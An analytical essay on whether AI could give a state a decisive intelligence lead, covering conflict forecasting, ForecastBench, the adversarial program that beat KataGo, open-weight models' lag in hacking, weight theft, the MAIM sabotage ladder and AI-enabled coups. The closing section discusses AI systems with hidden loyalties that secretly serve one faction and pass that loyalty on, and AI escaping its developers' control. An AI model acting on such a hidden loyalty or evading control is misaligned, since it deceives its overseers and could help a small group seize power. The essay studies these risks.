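Researchers who forecast wars publish their methods and errors, so there is much better evidence about their forecasts than about secret systems. The best-known project is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, or VIEWS. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes its latest contest, in which 13 teams entered 24 models. The teams forecast how many people would die each month in conflicts that involved a government, either in every country or in squares about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East. They tested their models on the years 2018 to 2023, then used data up to April 2024 to make real forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025.

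The organisers asked for a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, because an average can hide a small chance of many deaths. An average of 1.2 deaths could mean an 80% chance of one death and a 20% chance of two, or a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 120. A government would treat the second case as a possible massacre.

Peace is so common that a forecast of "no deaths" is usually right. Hegre and colleagues report that 87% of country-months had none, as did 99% of the smaller squares. In an earlier VIEWS contest, on changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss wars in places that had been peaceful.

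By February 2025, more than halfway through the new forecast period, the organisers' own benchmark led at both levels, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which launched the contest. The benchmark, Conflictology, essentially assumes that the coming months will resemble the recent past. The models described in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) were close behind it for the smaller squares. These models had beaten simple benchmarks fairly consistently on the 2018 to 2023 tests, so AI does add something, though not reliably in a live contest. Mittermaier and colleagues say that current systems are much better at predicting where violence is likely than when it will break out.

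Armed conflict is easier to predict in countries that have recently had it. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) counts an outbreak whenever a country at peace has a month with at least one death from armed conflict, which gives 2,112 outbreaks. Just after a conflict stops, the chance that it will start again is close to 40%. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the previous conflict, and anyone who reads the news could guess many of them. After ten years of peace, the monthly risk is only about 0.2%, and predicting those outbreaks is the "hard problem" of the title.

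Mueller and Rauh tried to forecast outbreaks of violence using more than four million newspaper articles from some 190 countries. One program sorted the articles into topics, and another learned which mixtures of topics came before violence. In countries with a recent war, the forecasts relied mostly on the history of fighting. News about trade, business and international relations became more useful in peaceful countries, partly because such stories grew rarer before an outbreak. Mueller and Rauh found that combining the history of fighting with news topics could forecast some of the hard cases, in which a country had no recent war.

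The low base rate still limits how the forecasts can be used. Among 100 countries that have each had a decade of peace, conflict would break out between two and three times a year. A program that caught 90% of these outbreaks and raised a false alarm in 5% of peaceful months would give about two correct alarms a year and 60 false ones. Mueller and Rauh suggest ranking countries by risk and acting above a cut-off that depends on how much the action costs and how well it works. Sending mediators 60 times when they weren't needed might be worth it to prevent two wars, but mobilising an army that often could easily start one.

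Forecasts also get worse quickly as they extend further ahead. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents a model trained only on where and when past violence occurred, which still beats an older VIEWS model that also used political and economic data. The newer model's score for ranking violent places above peaceful ones, where 1 is perfect, falls from about 0.6 at the start of the forecast period to below 0.25 at the end. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) uses a six-month horizon because twelve months probably exceeds the limits of reliable prediction.

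### When a service can see the troops

Intelligence services have better evidence than newspapers, but they can still make wrong predictions. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States could see more than 150,000 soldiers gathering near the border and had intelligence about Moscow's plans. It warned publicly that an invasion was coming. French intelligence also knew about the troops but thought Vladimir Putin would choose another option, because conquering Ukraine would have what General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, later called a monstrous cost. The French were right about the cost. American officials correctly predicted the invasion but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

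In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer model with about 40,000 weighted factors to compare Soviet strength with American strength, which it set at 100. According to a 1990 report for the White House, released in 2015, the KGB considered a Soviet score of 60 safe, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Soviet officers abroad were meanwhile collecting signs of a surprise nuclear attack, which the United States was not planning. Because Moscow had asked for alarming details, some officers reported ones they did not believe. More computing power would have processed these reports faster but would not have made them more accurate.

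### Forecasting a rival's choices

AI has become good at forecasting public events. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, says that AI forecasts are now comparable in accuracy to experts' forecasts. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but independent tests also suggest this.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the probabilities that models and people give to future events by their squared distance from what happened. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 after adjusting for difficulty, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute expected models to catch up around November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, with a plausible range from the end of 2025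 to early 2028. Far stronger models have come out since, so the best may already match superforecasters.

An AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a contest on a public forecasting site. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* found that when every entrant in a later AI tournament used a leading model, the software around the model made much more difference. That would make a long lead harder for a state to keep, because rivals can write such software too.

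An AI that matched the best human forecasters would still be valuable, because a government could ask it for updated odds on ten thousand questions every morning, which no panel of experts could supply. But the best human forecasters are often wrong, and most questions in forecasting tournaments are about things nobody is trying to hide from them.

A rival's leaders can deliberately make themselves hard to predict. Suppose an attacker must choose between two mountain passes and the defender can guard only one. If the attacker decides by tossing a coin, no forecaster, however intelligent, can expect to be right more than half the time, but a spy who sees the coin land can be right every time. For choices like these, stolen secrets are more useful than better predictions, which lends some support to Turchin's emphasis on information.

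Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI might one day bridge that gap by inferring roughly what leaders said in a private meeting from their known behavior. Such inference seems most plausible for routine decisions by officials who have made many similar ones, and least plausible for a decision to start a war, which most leaders make once or never.

### Why skill at Go does not carry over

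Turchin compares AI winning a nuclear war to AI winning at Go, which assumes that politics resembles a board game. Pruet and colleagues explain that games suit machine learning because the programmer can either supply examples of good play or define success, such as winning. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program that beat the world's best players, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and got a clear result each time. A program can't replay the Cuban missile crisis, and historians still argue about who won it.

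AI can beat skilled people at games that involve hidden information. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat four leading poker professionals over 120,000 hands without seeing their cards. In 2022 Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of regular players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray one another. But the rules of poker fix which cards an opponent might hold, and Diplomacy has a fixed map and a short list of legal moves. A real government can do something that the designers of a simulation didn't include, or pursue a goal that its rival hasn't thought of.

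Opponents also adapt, even in Go. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It won by encircling stones in a way that KataGo handled badly, though it did not play Go well in general. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo still had this flaw after playing millions of games. A rival state would have strong reason to search for a similar flaw in a system that predicted its actions.

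Games may be a better guide to the parts of a conflict that people can model well, such as moving supplies. Pruet and colleagues point out that a move can look attractive until someone thinks far enough ahead to see the trap. A side whose AI plans further ahead could set traps the other side could not see. That would be a real military advantage, but only if the model of the supply routes is right and the other side doesn't have similar software.

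### Israel before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies attacked Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had one of the world's most capable intelligence services and had watched Gaza closely for years. More than a year earlier it had obtained a roughly 40-page Hamas attack plan, which the New York Times later described. The plan involved rockets, drones to knock out border cameras and automated guns, and fighters crossing in large numbers on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. The attackers carried out much of it.

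An analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, also gave a warning, reporting in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but thought the scenario imaginary. On the night before the attack, officers noticed that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards. Senior commanders discussed this and other signs for hours but sent only small reinforcements. The army's own inquiry, published in 2025, blamed a long-standing belief that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas did not want a full-scale war.

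That belief had also damaged collection. Unit 8200 stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios in 2022 because it considered this a waste of effort.

Better AI might not have changed the outcome. A program might have matched the exercise to the plan sooner, but the analyst had already matched them three months before the attack. A model trained on data from previous years might well have rated such an attack unlikely, as the commanders did, since Hamas had never attempted anything so large. The unit was already enthusiastic about the technology. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, who resigned in 2024, had published a book in 2021 about combining human and artificial intelligence.

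The commanders may have asked for too much certainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a major attack on any given night was one in 2,000, and that signs like these would appear on 90% of the nights before an attack and 2% of other nights. Once the signs appeared, the chance of an attack would have been only about 2%. That would have been far too low to justify arresting someone or bombing Gaza first, but more than enough to justify waking the soldiers along the border, even if they were woken for nothing about seven nights a year.

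## Would a lead be recognised, and how long would it last?

Israel's commanders had a copy of the Hamas plan and still misjudged what Hamas would do. A government assessing whether it could dominate its rivals has a harder job, because it must also judge strengths that they hide or exaggerate. Turchin worried that a state might never realise it had a decisive lead, or might wrongly believe it had one and start a world war by acting on that belief. He thought that if neither side could tell whether it was ahead, both might hold back.

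Turchin proposed that the state gain informational dominance first, so that it would know how far behind its rivals were. He thought the people who built the bombe probably knew they were ahead. The Axis messages they read mentioned no codebreaking successes, and the Axis did not switch to harder codes, which he would have expected it to do if it had similar machines.

The Atlantic war doesn't fit this well. German naval codebreakers were reading the Allied convoy cipher, yet the German navy kept using Enigma. Britain eventually found evidence of the leak in decrypted Enigma messages, which gives Turchin some support. But it replaced the convoy cipher only in June 1943, more than a year after the Germans had begun to read much of it.

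### The missile gap and other mistakes

In the late 1950s the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons but was not sure of it. Many Americans believed the Soviet Union was overtaking them in long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Satellite photographs later showed how few missiles the Soviets had, and in September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

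Spying showed the United States that it was ahead, much as Turchin would have hoped. But a state that reveals its lead in order to benefit from it also gives its rival a reason to catch up quickly. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced in a speech how much stronger the United States was, so Khrushchev knew that his bluff had failed. The next year he sent missiles to Cuba, from which they could reach American cities, and some historians think the speech was one of his reasons.

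Spies can also fail to see how large a secret programme is. After signing a treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s, the Soviet Union built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people to make them. Western services had suspicions, but they learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

A service can estimate how much it is missing by comparing independent sources. Suppose hackers find 80 secret weapons sites and a human agent lists 50, of which 40 are also on the hackers' list. The hackers have found four-fifths of the agent's sites, so they may have found about four-fifths of all sites, which would make the total about 100. The two lists together cover 90, leaving about ten unknown.

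That estimate fails if both sources miss the same sites. The most secret sites may have no records on a network and be unknown to everyone in the agent's department, so neither source would find them. A rival that has discovered both the hackers and the agent could also feed them matching lists, making the service think it had found nearly everything. Informational dominance therefore reduces the problem of knowability, but a state can't prove from its stolen secrets alone that it has them all.

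### A model of a race

More knowledge, even if accurate, might not make a contest safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models several teams racing to create the first powerful AI. In the model, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

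A team gets 1 if it wins with an AI that works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the levels of safety at which no team could do better by changing its own choice. The answer depends on what the teams know:

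- If they know nobody's capability, they all choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*).
- If each knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks.
- If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up.

Safety can't go above 1 in any of these cases. Under the third rule, a leader will be careful only if it is well ahead. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it took more care, the runner-up would have a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake.

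The formulas give the following chances of disaster for three invented races.

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Learning about rivals makes the first race more dangerous, but it makes the second safer than it would be if each team knew only its own capability. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability.

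Intelligence services could put the same pressure on governments. If a service reports that a rival is close behind, the government may deploy a missile-tracking system before anyone has tested it properly. The risk is lower if the government knows it has a large lead, because it has time to test the system first.

Other parts of the model don't apply to intelligence work. The model's race ends when one team wins, while spying continues after any success. Its teams can't steal from each other, sabotage each other or lie. The teams all have the same kind of information, so the model doesn't cover Turchin's case, in which one state knows nearly everything and the others know little. A failed hacking tool also usually harms fewer people than the disaster in the model.

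Not knowing a rival's strength is also less frightening in the model than in real life. The teams don't know who is ahead, but they know the range of possible capabilities and never exaggerate a rival's strength. During the missile gap, Americans feared a Soviet force that did not exist, and better information removed one reason for alarm. Armstrong and colleagues would rather reduce enmity, for example through shared projects, and they admit that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

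### How long is long enough?

A lead is useful if it lasts longer than the time needed to turn it into power. If a lead lasts for time *L*, and a state takes *r* to recognise it and *b* to build and deploy something with it, the state has *L* − *r* − *b* left to use it. Suppose a service has a seven-month lead in hacking. If it takes one month to recognise the lead and four to break into a rival's networks and read what it finds, it has two months left.

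Weapons usually take much longer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for the US Congress, reported in 2025 that major American weapons programmes expected to take nearly 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap drones within two years under its Replicator programme, but according to press reports it had only hundreds by the deadline. Countries at war can move faster. In December 2023 Ukraine set a target of making a million small drones the following year, and it made more.

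The rule is a little too strict for weapons. If a weapon designed by AI takes four years to build and the rival starts on the same design seven months later, the leader may still have the weapon seven months before anyone else. But the leader would need the rival not to notice, catch up or find a countermeasure during those four years, and nuclear powers have many ways to protect their forces. A lead in hacking is different because the access may disappear as soon as the rival can find and repair the same flaws with an equally good model.

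### How far behind are rivals?

A rival service can download open-weight models, so they give a rough minimum for what it could use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind* means how long ago the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, reached the same level. Two recent estimates cover hacking: AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and an October 2026 figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

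| Estimate | Abilities compared | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

All of these leads are shorter than one year, which Turchin considered the likely maximum for a decisive advantage. They are long enough to run a hacking campaign and perhaps a wartime production drive, but not to build a new fleet of satellites or submarines.

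A lead of a few months can still make a large difference. At the rate of progress AISI estimated in February, a model six months behind the leading one could only complete hacking tasks less than half as long.

The gap also depends on the test. In AISI's mid-2026 comparison, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short hacking exercises as closed models released four months earlier. On AISI's simulated networks, it only matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than exercises to test on. The comparison also does not show whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

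The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at attacking systems.

None of these estimates directly measures the lead of one intelligence service over another. An American service might get a model before its release, and a Chinese one might use a model that its maker never publishes. Either might also lack the chips to run many copies. The estimates suggest that a service relying on a commercial model should plan for a lead that lasts months, since even a rival with no advanced AI industry will soon be able to download something similar.

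### Theft and imitation

A rival can shorten the lead by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model can do. The thief avoids paying for training but still needs chips to run the model. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. Stealing weights should be harder than reading messages, but a state could bribe employees as well as hack computers.

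Imitation, or distillation, is slower but does not require a break-in. A developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this with its Claude models.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking. American companies block many hacking requests, which plausibly leaves an imitator with fewer examples to copy. A lead in a specialised skill that companies restrict could then last longer than a lead in general ability. Epoch AI's estimates fit this, with a lag of six to seven months in hacking and about four months overall, although the two estimates come from different times and tests.

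Secret services also lose their own tools. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, its method of breaking into Windows computers, for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Four weeks later, attackers used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. Russia used it against Ukraine in June. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

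A rival that steals the model an agency uses still lacks the agency's data and sources. Those may be the most durable part of an intelligence lead, though a defector or a change of cipher can end that advantage too.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival that sees a dangerous lead coming may attack before the leader can use it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that looks likely to give one country control over the rest. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could destroy it in return. They think the great powers are already in this situation. A rival would have a reason to act whether the leader controlled a very powerful AI or lost control of it, because either would put the rival in danger.

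They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. A rival spies on a company's messages, buildings and employees' phones.
2. It steals weights or secretly sabotages the project, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. It openly uses cyberattacks against data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. It attacks the data centres or power plants with physical weapons.
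5. It widens the conflict and threatens things unrelated to AI.

Secret sabotage could be hard to recognise, because training runs often go wrong and engineers might blame an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that a state could protect its project by moving it underground. Building underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still do damage, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

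To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. An AI inspector might check a company's code and report only whether the company was following the rules. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

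The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that MAIM is already the default. It works only if each government expects its rivals to take the threat seriously, risk a confrontation, and either stop the project or fight a total war. States have often failed to act against much clearer threats. North Korea, for instance, correctly bet that nobody would do enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. The clear warnings that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would help, but the more MAIM depends on such arrangements, the less likely it seems that it is already in place.

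Another objection is that sabotage might delay the leader by only a few months. thezvi expects sabotage to become harder as AI takes over more of the work and checks for errors. But if the leader is only four to seven months ahead, a delay of a few months could wipe out most of its lead. Sabotage therefore looks more useful for keeping rivals level than for stopping a technology permanently.

Detection may be the most serious problem. Training the largest models takes huge data centres that satellites can see, but thezvi warns that a state could hide its work better by accepting some loss of efficiency. A commenter on his essay added that some major advances had come from better prompts and extra training after the main run, which leave much less to see. Inspections would help, but a state that cheated successfully could gain a great deal.

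Narrow uses would be even harder to detect. An agency that used a commercial model to read stolen documents might share a data centre with banks and hospitals, and its work would look like theirs from outside. A rival might not know there was anything to sabotage, and attacking the company could harm millions of customers without hurting the agency much. MAIM may therefore discourage a conspicuous race to superintelligence but do little to prevent the secret lead that Turchin described.

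Physical attacks could also start the war they were supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are probably unnecessary and want states to develop better cyberattacks instead. Even cyberattacks could be dangerous if a power cut spread further than the attacker expected, or if the victim mistook the sabotage for the first stage of an invasion.

### Could a short lead become permanent?

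Some people think a few months' lead could become permanent if AI took over AI research. Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine. Once the leader's AI systems could do most of the work of building better ones, each generation would speed up work on the next. The systems might also remove shortages by designing faster chips or increasing the energy supply. Any gap would then widen, and the leader could eventually develop weapons to disarm its rivals and stop their AI programmes.

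If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the previous rate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if progress became this fast.

But the rival would get the same increase in speed six months later. If a shortage of chips or harder remaining problems then slowed research, the rival could catch up. To keep its lead, the leader would need progress to continue without such limits, or it would have to use those six months to stop its rival. Stopping the rival raises all the earlier difficulties about nuclear retaliation.

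Experience so far does not show the gap widening in this way. Amadori and colleagues also quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". At the end of that period, open models were still months rather than years behind. The doctrine could still be right, because AI may not yet do enough of the research to start the process, but an intelligence service has little reason to count on a permanent lead now.

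The doctrine depends on general AI, and usually on superintelligence, so it does not support Turchin's claim about narrow AI. A program that tracks submarines does not design a better submarine tracker, let alone better chips, and rivals can catch up while it is in use. A system that could do AI research from start to finish would no longer be narrow in ability.

Amadori and colleagues describe two other views in which no state gains a permanent lead. In what they call the replacement doctrine, AI takes over a great deal of human work but never becomes powerful enough for one state to overcome all the others. In the extinction doctrine, it does become that powerful, but nobody can control it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly share the second view. They think a state that automated AI research at full speed would probably lose control of the resulting AI, which would then hold the lead instead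 of the state.

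## Why would such a lead concentrate power inside the state that holds it?

The people in a state want different things, and very few of them would get to use its lead over rivals. Power becomes concentrated as fewer people control the state's decisions and the rest lose the ability to check them. An intelligence lead could encourage this partly because most of the tools work as well at home as abroad. A model that can search a foreign ministry's archive can also search a newspaper's, and a program that maps a foreign general's contacts can also map an opposition leader's.

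Secrecy adds to the danger because it protects any official who misuses the lead. Officials also have a legitimate reason to tell almost nobody about the lead, since a rival that learns which software flaw an agency is using will fix it. During the American atomic monopoly, even Senator McMahon did not know how many bombs the country had.

None of this means that anyone would try to seize power, or succeed. Seizing a country is normally very hard because it takes the help of many other people.

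### Rulers and their supporters

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers, tax collectors and clerks. The best-known theory of this dependence is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader must keep. In a democracy this coalition may include millions of voters, while a military ruler may need only a few dozen officers.

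A leader can reward supporters with public goods, such as clean water, or with private ones, such as money and jobs. Suppose a water system costs $100 million. If the leader needs 50,000 supporters, the same money would give each of them $2,000, and they may well prefer the water. If the leader needs only 50, it would give each of them $2 million, and they would rather have the cash. The theory therefore predicts that a leader who needs fewer supporters will do less for everyone else.

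Supporters who switch to a challenger can't be sure the challenger will keep them after winning. If the coalition has *W* members and the selectorate has *S*, a defector's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is roughly *W*/*S*. In a simplified version of the theory, the leader controls revenue *R* each year. A challenger can promise all of it to defectors in the first year, but afterwards pays only what any established leader would. If supporters value next year's money at a fraction *δ* of this year's, the leader has to spend *R*(1 − *δ*)/(1 − *δW*/*S*) a year to keep them loyal.

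With a revenue of $1 billion, a selectorate of 100,000 and *δ* = 0.9, the formula gives these results.

| Essential supporters | Yearly cost of loyalty | Cost per supporter | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $182 million | $3,600 | $818 million |
| 1,000 | $101 million | $101,000 | $899 million |
| 50 | $100 million | $2 million | $900 million |

Cutting the coalition from 1,000 people to 50 saves the leader less than $1 million a year, so money would be a poor reason to do it. The larger gain is freedom over policy, because the leader then has to satisfy only 50 people, all of them very well paid.

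The evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that most of its main statistical results failed once the analysis properly controlled for democracy, and the theory's creators published new tests in reply. The basic point about a ruler's dependence on supporters doesn't rest on those results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies that point to AI. It argues that a dictator's supporters can now abandon or overthrow him, but that he would no longer need them if AI loyal to him could run the army and the bureaucracy.

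### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik 2012) opens with David Hume's remark that a despot might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". According to *Contracting on Violence*, when a dictator faces a large, organised and possibly violent opposition, only the army can defeat it, so the army can ask for more independence or a say in policy in return.

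Sheena Chestnut Greitens studied the same problem in secret police forces. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), she argued that rulers have to choose between preparing for a coup and preparing for an uprising. Rulers who fear a coup divide security work among rival agencies and staff them from a narrow group they trust. Against an uprising, a single agency that recruits widely works better, because its officers know more people and hear more. Divided agencies share little information and understand the public poorly, so they tend to use more violence. Violence fell in Taiwan after Chiang Kai-shek unified his agencies in the 1950s, and it rose in the Philippines after Ferdinand Marcos fragmented his.

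AI surveillance might make it easier for a ruler to recruit only people he trusts, because he could still learn about the public from phones and cameras. Repression leads frightened people to pretend they support him, which leaves him unsure when he is in danger. Surveillance might reduce that uncertainty, though some people would learn to pretend on their phones as well.

South Korea shows how badly a ruler can misjudge his own guards. On October 26, 1979, Kim Jae-gyu, the head of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency, shot President Park Chung-hee and Park's chief bodyguard at a private dinner. Kim and the bodyguard had been competing for influence. General Chun Doo-hwan, who ran a military security agency, took charge of the investigation. In December he used it to arrest the army's chief of staff, and he soon controlled the country.

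R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argued in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) that the usual version of the dilemma is too simple. Soldiers who overthrow a ruler inherit his enemies, so a strong enemy can make them more loyal. In their model, disloyalty becomes a danger when the ruler and the army disagree about how serious the threat is, because the army may then have less reason to stay loyal than the ruler thinks. An intelligence service is in an unusual position because it is the main source of the ruler's beliefs about threats.

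### What a service can hide from its ruler

An intelligence service that alone understands a threat has some freedom to act as it likes. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) makes this point about protests. Officials sent to stop protests cannot control all of them, and those who know which ones are beyond their control can use that knowledge to defy orders. A service can also exaggerate the threat. In the earlier example of a search for plotters, only about 1% of the 303,000 people flagged were guilty. The service could show a minister fifty real plotters from that list and ask for money to investigate everyone else. The minister could not easily tell how typical the fifty were.

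*Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models a related problem, in which a security agency uses its budget for its own purposes. The ruler has one unit of resources. He gives the agency a budget *B* and promises it a share *s* of the remaining 1 − *B*, which is the spoils of power. The agency spends *p* of its budget on protecting him and diverts the rest, *d* = *B* − *p*. He stays in power with probability *p*, and if he falls, both get nothing.

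The agency can divert resources in two ways. It can use them to gain influence over the ruler, which Dragu and Przeworski call politics, and raise its share of the spoils from *s* to *s* + *d* at his expense. Or it can use them for corruption, making *γd* elsewhere without reducing his share, where *γ* measures how profitable corruption is.

If politics is the only option, the agency's expected gain is *p*(*s* + *d*)(1 − *B*). It diverts nothing as long as its promised share is at least as large as its budget, because it would lose more by endangering the ruler than it would gain in influence. The ruler does best by setting *B* = *s* = 1/3, which keeps the agency small and secures its loyalty with a third of the spoils.

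Dragu and Przeworski prove that corruption can be more dangerous to a ruler than politics, even though it takes nothing from him directly. Once *γ* is above 2/3, the ruler has to cut the agency's budget to keep it honest, which leaves less for his protection. Both he and the agency end up worse off than if the agency could only play politics. In *Strength in Numbers?*, Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) use another model to show that when agencies are corrupt, higher security spending can go with a weaker ability to repress.

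The same model gives a rough idea of what a perfectly obedient system would be worth. Such a system would divert nothing and need no share of the spoils, so the ruler would choose *B* to maximize *B*(1 − *B*). The last row below shows this case.

| Security agency | Budget | Its share of the spoils | Ruler's chance of survival | Ruler's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can play politics | 1/3 | 1/3 | 33% | 0.15 |
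| Can play politics or profit from corruption (*γ* = 1) | 1/4 | 1/3 | 25% | 0.13 |
| Obeys perfectly | 1/2 | none | 50% | 0.25 |

In the model, the ruler would spend 50% more on security if the agency could not play politics than if it could, and would still be much better off. The numbers depend on the model's simple assumptions, especially that the ruler knows exactly what the agency could gain by cheating him. But the result suggests why a ruler might want obedient machines even if they were no better than people at finding opponents.

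### Three ways AI could change this

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to take over a country. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and identifies three risk factors.

One reason is that AI could be made loyal to a single leader. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order or report it to a journalist, but a leader could replace them with AI that obeys only him. The head of government is most likely to gain from this, because he already has the authority to give most of the orders. He could argue, for instance, that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief. This could also lead to lock-in, in which nobody can remove or change a ruler or system any longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out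 that human loyalty may waver, whereas a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workers with fresh copies.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve an institution but secretly serves someone else. Senior executives at the company that supplies the AI would be best placed to arrange this, because they control how it is trained. A foreign intelligence service might also try. Forethought warns that models with a hidden loyalty could build the same loyalty into the next generation.

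In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says he thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why a small part of an army can sometimes carry out a coup. Most soldiers want to end up on the winning side and avoid killing each other, so plotters seize a radio station and a few important buildings to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded.

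The last risk factor is exclusive access to very capable AI. A few people might use it to plan a campaign against their opponents, find legal loopholes or hack military systems, while nobody else had a comparable system to resist them with. The most power goes to whoever controls access, which could be the service that runs the system, the head of government or the company's executives. They might also conceal how capable it was.

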